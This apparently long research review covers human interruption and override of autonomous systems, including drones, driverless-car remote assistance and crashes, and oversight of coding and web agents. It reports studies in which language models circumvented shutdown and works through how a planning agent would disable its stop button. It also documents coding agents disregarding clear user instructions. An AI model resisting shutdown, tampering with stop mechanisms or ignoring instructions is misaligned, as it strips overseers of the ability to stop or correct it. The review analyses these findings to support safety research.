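In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that interruptions can harm a neural policy even when it isn't learning from them. They trained a simulated drone to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft. The drone could see the destination only occasionally, so its policy had a memory. During an override, this memory kept updating on manoeuvres that the policy hadn't chosen.

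Each scenario was flown as a pair, with and without an override, from the same starting conditions. The drone collided after handback in 15% of pairs where the uninterrupted flight had no collision. In 23%, it failed a mission it would otherwise have completed. To separate the effect of the policy's memory from that of being in a different place, the memory from interrupted flights was copied into uninterrupted ones. This raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory at handback made matters worse because it also erased useful information.

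The best remedy was to give the policy its last proposed action and a flag showing whether someone had replaced it. Redesigned policies with these inputs cut collisions to 4–6% and failed missions to 7–14%. When one human operator did the interrupting, failures fell from about 65% to 21–25%. A policy with a memory therefore shouldn't ignore interruptions completely, because it needs to detect them to carry on properly afterwards.

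Conrad and colleagues also stopped the actor, but not the critic, from learning directly from the overridden steps. This doesn't make the policy safely interruptible, because the critic's estimates can still penalise the steps that led up to an override. The overrides in training started at random times, so the policy could do little to avoid them.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

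The models might have treated finishing the problems as the more important instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in their tests of three models, though they don't claim that such instructions always work. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suggests instead that the models learned to get around obstacles during training. Neither explanation requires a model to have lost reward through past interruptions, so these results are weak evidence about the problem Orseau and Armstrong studied.

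### Ignoring interruptions or learning from them

Safe interruptibility means that interruptions do not change the choices a policy would have made without them. Most of the methods in the previous section, however, rely on the supervisor's takeovers to change the policy.

A learner can ignore how often people intervene and still learn from what they do, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. If a person drives the warehouse robot along a shortcut it has never tried, Q-learning updates its estimate of how well the shortcut works, and the robot may take it later. HIL-SERL similarly estimates future reward as if the policy will choose the next action. An idealised version with a table of values would learn from a correction without learning to expect another.

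The conflict does arise in methods that treat the interruption itself as a signal. RLIF's penalty for takeovers would teach the warehouse robot to stay inside, the outcome Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. HG-DAgger instead trains the robot to copy the person, so it has no reward to protect and no reason to avoid her. But if she turns the robot around whenever it rains, it will learn to turn around by itself, perhaps on dry days too.

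### Can a learner tell a correction from a mere interruption?

One compromise is to sort the interruptions and learn only from the instructive ones. *Physical AI* recommends recording the intent behind each intervention, because pulling a robot back for protection and showing it how to recover are different training signals.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a system that sets a car's speed using map data. The paper distinguishes mandatory takeovers, which happen because the system has reached its limits, from voluntary ones, which reflect the driver's preferences. The system should learn only from voluntary takeovers. It shifts each pedal correction up to three seconds earlier, because people react late, and then averages the correction with the existing speed plan,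 because people also overreact.

In a simulator study with 43 participants, drivers were more satisfied with the adaptive system and intervened less. But the route included no situations that required a takeover, so the researchers skipped the sorting step. Everyone also drove the adaptive version second, when they knew the route better. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks separated the two kinds of takeover in recorded drives, so automatic sorting seems feasible for this system.

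Their categories wouldn't suit every policy, though. A driver has to brake for a pedestrian the car has failed to detect, and learning from that takeover is more important than learning what speed the driver prefers.

The learner's own data may not settle the question. If a person stops the warehouse robot just outside the door, the record looks much the same whether they did it because of rain or because the robot was about to hit a van. Conrad and colleagues' flag shows that an override happened, but not why. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from interventions that a driver repeats over several drives. That would filter out random interventions, but it would keep the frequent rain stops and might discard the single stop that prevented a crash. The quality of the replacement action isn't a reliable clue either, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that genuine corrections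 are often little better than what the robot was doing.

Sorting interruptions also gets harder as the policy improves. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time. If 70 of 100 interruptions carry a lesson, it passes on 63 real lessons and 3 false ones. If only 5 do, because most are routine stops, it passes on an average of 4.5 real lessons and 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of the lessons the policy receives are false.

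The most dependable solution is probably to ask the person whether each interruption was a routine stop or a correction. She could have one button for "stop" and another for "that was a mistake", or label the interruptions afterwards if there is no time to choose. The policy shouldn't be able to influence these labels, because it could earn more reward by having corrections count as routine stops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

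### What the theorems don't cover

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a separate table entry for every state and action. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so learning in one state can change its behaviour in another. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push it into. They suggest training more often on steps far from any interruption, but didn't test this.

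The guarantees also apply in the limit, so a learner could avoid interruptions for a long time before it stopped. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible. Evolution strategies, one such method, adapted to interruptions in Langlois and Everitt's tests. Planned interruptions need a different approach. A robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should take the shutdown into account, for example by putting down whatever it is carrying.

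The largest gap concerns agents that plan using a model of their operator. Suppose the warehouse robot can disable its stop button for a penalty of 0.1. Q-learning does not disable the button, because it already estimates the value of going outside at 1.0. A planner whose model predicts that people will stop half its trips estimates 0.5 for going outside, 0.8 for staying in, and 0.9 for disabling the button and then going outside, so it disables the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this as the default for any agent that understands how being switched off would affect its goals.

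An agent that plans ahead doesn't necessarily learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an idealised planner, which can learn any deterministic computable environment, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense that holds on average over time. They model interruptions as part of the agent, so the planner chooses its actions as if none will occur. No real computer could run this planner, and the proof doesn't cover a planner that predicts its operator's decisions and plans around them.

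Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that foresee a shutdown. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to stop it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural solutions involve rejecting this assumption.

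However, making the agent averse to tampering may not be enough. If the warehouse planner receives a further penalty of 0.2 for tampering, disabling the button is worth only 0.7. The planner then leaves the button alone and stays inside, which is worth 0.8, so it still avoids the interruption.

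## What has happened when remote operators advise or drive vehicles?

Remote operators have made mistakes when advising driverless vehicles and when driving them. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered a question about it. By November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and the three best documented happened at 2 to 9 mph. The companies don't disclose how often their staff help or how often the help works, so these cases don't show whether remote advice or remote driving is safer.

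### Who drives the vehicle

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies that operate driverless cars or trucks. Six replied that their staff provide only *remote assistance*, meaning they give the vehicle information or advice while it drives itself. Tesla also allows *remote driving*, in which a person controls the vehicle's motion from a distance.

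Aurora's driverless trucks ask for help with situations such as an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility staff can suggest or approve driving choices that go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the onboard system can still reject, adjust or delay the manoeuvre.

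Waymo's agents handle tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to a pool of agents, and whoever takes it usually spends only seconds on it before moving on to another car. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before an agent answers. The cars can also reject a suggestion or delay following it. In one example, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.

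Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These are shares of all sessions, so they don't show whether the total number of sessions fell. Motional can also use the plans that its staff review as training data, so advice may affect the policy's later behaviour as well as the current trip.

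Tesla's staff can advise a car, change its path, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla argues that direct control lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

In the blending formula, remote driving raises the operator's authority weight, λ, to 1, within a speed limit that she can't override. Advice leaves λ at 0, but it can still determine what the vehicle does. For example, if a stopped car is waiting for a yes or a no, whether it moves may depend on the operator's answer.

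Waymo has also built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

### Staffing and delay

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff handle the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

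These numbers set a loose upper limit on how often people help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the fleet drives about 4 million miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and nobody paused, the agents could answer about 1.4 million requests, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true number of requests must be lower because agents do pause, but the staffing figures alone aren't enough to work out how much lower.

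The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that followed the letters, collected these figures:

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
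| Motional | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Delay matters most when the remote operator is driving. Suppose the video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the operator, she takes a second to react, and her command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. Before the car responds to something that appears in front of it, it travels 5.8 metres at 10 mph but only 1.2 metres at 2 mph. A low speed limit therefore compensates for much of the delay, though Tesla's actual delay may be longer or shorter.

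The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it notes that no study or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote advice. It also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, partly because their connection is slower. An extra tenth of a second probably matters little for advice, since an agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. The scene can change in those seconds wherever the agent is, so the vehicle has to check that the advice still applies.

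### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote advice happened on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account that March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to this account, a school bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on such a road to stop for a bus showing these signals.

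The events then unfolded in this order:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus from behind, in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
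6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hit. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus weren't Waymo's, so the mistake wasn't unique to a driverless car. But the Waymo car had acted correctly until a person advised it.

In this account, the NTSB does not explain why the agent answered "No" or why the car accepted the answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question, or made some other mistake. The NTSB also does not say how confident the car's software was that the signals were active, or whether it compared the agent's answer with what the sensors detected. Waymo's letter describes how its cars refuse unsafe paths, but a factual answer is a different kind of advice, and the car may not have checked it in the same way.

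The car may also have weighed the answer sensibly and still made the wrong decision. Suppose its sensors made it 90% sure that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to about 8%. It is then reasonable to trust the agent over the sensors, but an 8% chance that children may be crossing the road is still far too high to justify driving past the bus. A car could wait or ask a second agent whenever the first one contradicts strong evidence from its sensors.

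Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That seems fair, because a vehicle can reject bad advice only if it has independent evidence that the advice is bad. The office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, while the staff without US licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture a second or two old would probably have shown them too.

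Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, had opened an evaluation of such incidents in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin school district reported the 12 January incident and another two days later, so the recall didn't end the problem. The NTSB describes the remote assistant's role only in the 12 January incident, so the other incidents may have had different causes.

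### Crashes under remote driving

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't move, so the safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for help. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that a remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the monitor had minor injuries but didn't need to go to hospital.

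The second crash happened in Austin in January 2026, at 3:44 a.m., according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the record that Tesla filed with NHTSA. A safety monitor had asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead, and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre.

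In May 2026, an empty Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) says the car went onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was helping it out of the road. As the operator kept trying to recover it, the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was injured.

All three speeds were within Tesla's 10 mph limit. The limit reduced the harm, since a car at 9 mph has 9% of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph, but it couldn't prevent collisions. In its letter, Tesla lists other protections, including acceleration limits and connection checks, but doesn't say whether the car will brake by itself when an operator steers it toward an obstacle. A safety filter that did this might have prevented at least the collisions with the fence and the barricade.

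There have since been two more such crashes. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, counted five in the data NHTSA had released by late November. Motorhead judged the remote operator at fault in all five. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. The fifth report doesn't explain why the operator was needed.

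Remote driving may become more important to Tesla with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If one gets stuck, an employee or police officer can't simply climb in and drive it away. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs on 3 September 2026.

### Why these failures don't settle the question

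The biggest gap in the data is the number of times that remote help went well, which Tesla hasn't disclosed. Five crashes in 50 remote drives would be a terrible record, while five in 50,000 might be a good one. Remote drives that end safely don't produce crash reports, so every remote intervention that appears in one is bound to have ended in a collision, as Electrek observes.

Tesla's remote drivers seem to crash more often per mile than its automated system. By Motorhead's count, Tesla's robotaxis had 43 crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, and remote operators were driving in about 12% of them. Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for rare cases, which suggests its operators drive far less than 12% of the miles. But they take over cars that are already stuck, often in awkward places, while the automated system mostly drives on ordinary roads. In Houston, a driver sitting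 in the car might also have hit the hidden stump.

The two designs also deal with different problems. Some of Waymo's requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, so even a very low rate of errors per request wouldn't show that advice is safer than driving when a car is stuck on a slope. A fair comparison would need vehicles in similar trouble, some given advice and others driven remotely. It would also have to count the cars that advice failed to free, because a stuck car may block traffic or an ambulance.

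Crash reports also record failures of remote driving better than failures of remote advice. Federal crash data include a car that touched a tree stump at 2 mph, but would not include a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone. The Austin incident came to light because the bus had cameras and the school district reported it. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. This is expected, since neither company allows remote driving, and it doesn't show how many of those crashes followed bad advice.

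Crash data can also fail to show that a remote operator was driving. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although according to the written descriptions, a remote operator was in control. In two of the five, including the barricade crash, the driver-type field didn't list a remote operator, so anyone who counted only the coded fields would miss them. Until May 2026, the public couldn't find those two in the written descriptions either, because Tesla kept the descriptions confidential.

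NHTSA's own research provides little evidence about remote operators. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The analysis separates crashes by whether the vehicle had a safety driver and whether the automation was engaged, but it has no category for remote operators. Recent totals may also be incomplete. NHTSA has audited Tesla for filing many reports several months or more after the crashes.

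### Intervention rates for delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery service Baemin, has published the kind of figures about its sidewalk robots that car companies withhold. The robots have made commercial deliveries in Seoul since February 2025. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that they now cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. These figures come from the company, not from an independent study.

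The 99.2% is a share of distance, so it doesn't give the number of interventions. The robots travel about 7,000 kilometres a month, and 0.8% of that is 56 kilometres. There would be about 2,800 interventions a month if a typical one covered 20 metres, or 280 if it covered 200 metres.

The fall in interventions is also hard to interpret because the operators' job changed. They used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a task only when it needs help. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people who watch a robot tend to step in when its progress stalls. Some of those robots would have recovered by themselves, so part of the fall may come from fewer unnecessary interventions rather than better robots. But operators who aren't watching may also miss problems that the robot doesn't detect.

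The change doesn't seem to have slowed deliveries. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%, so the robots covered about 41% more distance per minute. Faster robots could explain some of the increase, since the company introduced a new model in August 2026.

These rates don't apply to cars. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) reports that the new robot weighs less than 100 kilograms and has a top speed of 15 km/h. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has more than 200 times the robot's maximum kinetic energy. A robot that needs help can usually stop on the pavement and wait, while a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new danger. Lee's article also doesn't separate advice from remote driving or give a crash rate, so it can't show which kind of help works better. It does show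 that a company can publish its intervention rates and how they have changed.

### Why the companies withhold their rates

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Tesla and Nuro also said the information was confidential, and Nuro added that disclosing details could create security risks. Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies and that Aurora is confident in its procedures.

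May Mobility argued that companies don't measure these rates in a standard way, so comparing them could mislead people. One company might count every request, another only the requests that a person answered, and a third only the answers that changed the vehicle's path. Companies could address this by agreeing on definitions and publishing all three numbers. In its reply, Waymo claims that software improvements have materially reduced its requests per mile, but nobody outside the company can check this without figures.

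The companies said almost as little about past failures. Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Waymo treated the information as confidential, and Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter, although two of its remote-driving crashes had already happened. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, which it says would include any role its remote staff had played.

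The resulting Senate report accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". The companies had given their reasons before the report came out. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* quotes no new reply from them, but it repeats Waymo's main point that its agents advise the cars and don't control them.

Waymo also cites an outside audit. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote-assistance centres reviewing its training and procedures. TÜV SÜD found that Waymo followed the industry's recommended practice and that its agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving. The audit is useful evidence about what the agents do, but the letter includes no measurement of how often their answers are right.

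Working conditions vary between companies and probably affect accuracy too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Agents who answer occasional requests avoid the long, uneventful watching that wears down supervisors' attention, but they start each request with almost no awareness of what has been happening around the car.

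### Rules on remote operation

The United States has no federal standards for remote operation, according to the Senate report. No federal rule sets a maximum delay, a minimum number of staff per vehicle or a required qualification for operators. Since June 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but not routine interventions.

There is at least one narrow exception. An NHTSA exemption, whose terms bind only Zoox, lets the company demonstrate its vehicles on public roads. Zoox writes that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

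Some states have their own rules. California's Department of Motor Vehicles sets training requirements for remote staff, and Zoox says its programme meets them. Nuro writes that the department also reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Tesla's five crashes came to light through federal crash reports, and Waymo's school-bus incident came to light through a school district's complaints.

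Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance and is drafting a bill to regulate it. NHTSA is working on a broader set of safety requirements, which it hopes to complete before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the plan as a list of driving skills that an automated vehicle must have, with tests to measure them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, also wants companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews, who can't spare people to move the vehicles.

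That second aim could encourage companies to adopt remote driving, which is one way to move a stuck car quickly. But the tests of driving skill could miss failures like the one in Austin if they cover only the vehicle. The Waymo car would have passed a test of whether it stops for a school bus. To catch the mistake that followed, a test would have to include the remote assistant and sometimes give the car a wrong answer.

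## How do people guide or take over software agents?

People guide a software agent by sending it a message while it works, editing its plan or answering its questions. They override it by refusing an action, stopping the run, or doing some steps themselves before returning control. In small experiments, people working with agents usually completed far more tasks than the agents did alone. No study seems to have compared guidance with takeover on the same tasks.

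### What differs from a robot

The agents in this section are language models that use tools, such as a browser or a terminal. The model is the policy, and its actions are clicks, keystrokes and commands. It chooses each action based on its *context*, a record of the user's instructions, the model's past actions and their results. Users can add messages to this record, but the model still chooses the next action.

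The blending formula is little use for software agents. No action is halfway between clicking "Confirm" and clicking "Cancel", so λ is either 0 or 1 for any single action.

Pausing a software agent is much easier than pausing a robot. An agent that stops between two clicks doesn't drop anything or block a road, although a seat reservation may expire while it waits. Taking over therefore causes few of the problems that physical systems have when control is handed back. People can also undo many mistakes, for example by restoring an old version of a file.

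Some actions are permanent, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would include one or two. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the actions and couldn't see what happened afterwards.

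An agent can also misread or forget a message, and after a takeover it has to work out what the person changed.

### One booking, guided and taken over

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that supports both kinds of intervention. In one example, an employee asks the agent to book a shuttle to work for the next day. The agent writes a short step-by-step plan in plain language. The employee corrects the booking link and pick-up point, then accepts the plan.

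Suppose that halfway through, she realises she will be leaving from a different stop. With guidance, the rest might go like this:

1. She types "pick me up at the north gate instead".
2. The agent changes the stop in the booking form.
3. It checks everything that depends on the stop, such as the departure time and the free seats.
4. It asks her to approve the payment.

With takeover, she does the middle part herself:

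1. She pauses the agent and clicks in its browser window.
2. She changes the stop and picks a seat.
3. She hands back control.
4. The agent looks at the page again, notices the new stop and seat, and asks her to approve the payment.

Sending a message takes less effort, but the agent could skip the third step and book a shuttle that doesn't stop at the north gate. Taking over lets the user choose exactly the seat she wants. But the agent's context still contains the old stop and seat, so it might undo her changes if it doesn't look at the page again.

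Systems hand control back to the agent in different ways. Magentic-UI reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) uses a browser extension to record what the person clicks and types. A language model then removes irrelevant clicks, rewrites the rest in the format of the agent's own actions, and adds them to the agent's history. Commercial agents also offer takeover. For example, OpenAI's Operator lets users take control of its browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

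### Do agents act on what people tell them?

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who sent messages during 165 web tasks. Each message added a requirement, withdrew one or corrected a mistake. It arrived 60% of the way through the task, measured by the length of a run without the message.

When the message added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never got the message. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed 22% with the message and 8% without it. The scores without a message are low by design, since the researchers made sure that every message contained something the agent needed. The best model's failure on nearly half of the tasks, even after getting all the information, is more informative, although some of those tasks may have been too hard for it.

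An agent can acknowledge a message and still work from a page that doesn't reflect it. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when a message gave it a new starting point. It left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong journey.

The six models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But real users had similar trouble with Magentic-UI. In a study with 12 people, three complained that the agent didn't incorporate their changes to its plan, while four found that it followed plans faithfully. Several participants wanted to change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from there, which is sometimes possible in software but usually not with a robot.

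Coding agents disregard instructions more often than they forget them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 36% of these, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction. An ambiguous or incomplete instruction was a cause in 15%, and lost context was a cause in only 4%. These shares are approximate because the model's labels for causes matched human experts' labels 72% of the time.

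### Approving and refusing actions

An agent can also wait for permission before it acts. Refusing permission is a hard override, and it's the only kind that takes effect before an irreversible action does damage. Magentic-UI always asks for permission before an action that can't be undone, such as uploading a file, and never before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

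Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of plans. A plan gives users more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully.

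Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its announcement leaves out how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Even so, the gap is very large. People caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

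In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. When this safety filter blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission each time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and this review may work better when they have fewer requests to read.

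### When people step in

Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 do so in over 40%. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Anthropic suggests that people stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead.

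That explanation is reasonable, but these figures compare people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start and may attempt harder tasks. The shift also began from a default that required everyone to approve each action.

People interrupt Claude for many reasons besides mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the person had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude assigned these categories too.

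Studies disagree about whether agents ask for help more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. The two studies covered different users and periods, and may have counted questions differently.

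Baumann and colleagues also found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Most correction of coding agents therefore seems to happen after the agent stops. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers also intervening before the agent starts, by revising plans with it and suggesting solutions to keep it away from likely mistakes.

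Takeover looks rare in coding, but the data probably undercount it. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, only 9% of the problems had a visible resolution. Of these, the agent fixed 91% after the developer objected and 3% on its own, and the developer took over in the other 6%. But the study looked only for problems that a developer had complained about, so it would have missed most of those that the agent fixed before the developer complained, as well as cases where developers quietly edited the code themselves. The figures therefore don't show that objecting to the agent works better than taking over.

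Developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, doing so in 13% of visible resolutions. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

### Predicting interventions

If software could predict when someone will want to step in, the agent could pause at that point and otherwise work without interrupting them. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. They stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop, ignored a preference, or reached a page that was too complicated for it. The loops resemble the stalled progress that prompted people to take over robots in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study.

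The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

- "Hands-off" users almost never intervened.
- "Hands-on" users intervened often and traded control back and forth.
- "Collaborative" users made short, early interventions and nearly always handed back control.
- "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and 20 people are too few to show that these are natural types. But the last two groups show why counting interventions isn't enough, since fixing one field and giving up on the agent each count as one intervention.

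Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. Their best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. But the rule misses every intervention, while the published scores imply that the model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 in the test data and raised 8 false alarms.

They also built a smaller prediction model into a web agent and tried it with 16 people. Average ratings were 36.8% higher than the original participants had given the agent without the model. This is weak evidence that the predictions helped, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and four of the 16 had used the earlier version. The ratings also measured satisfaction, not whether people completed more tasks.

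### Does the pair do better than either alone?

*CowPilot* tested a web agent on 27 tasks, with three of the paper's authors as the users. The agent showed each action for up to five seconds before carrying it out, and the user could reject it, pause the agent or act by hand. The table shows the results with one language model that was strong for its time and one that was weak.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Average steps by the person |
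|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 |
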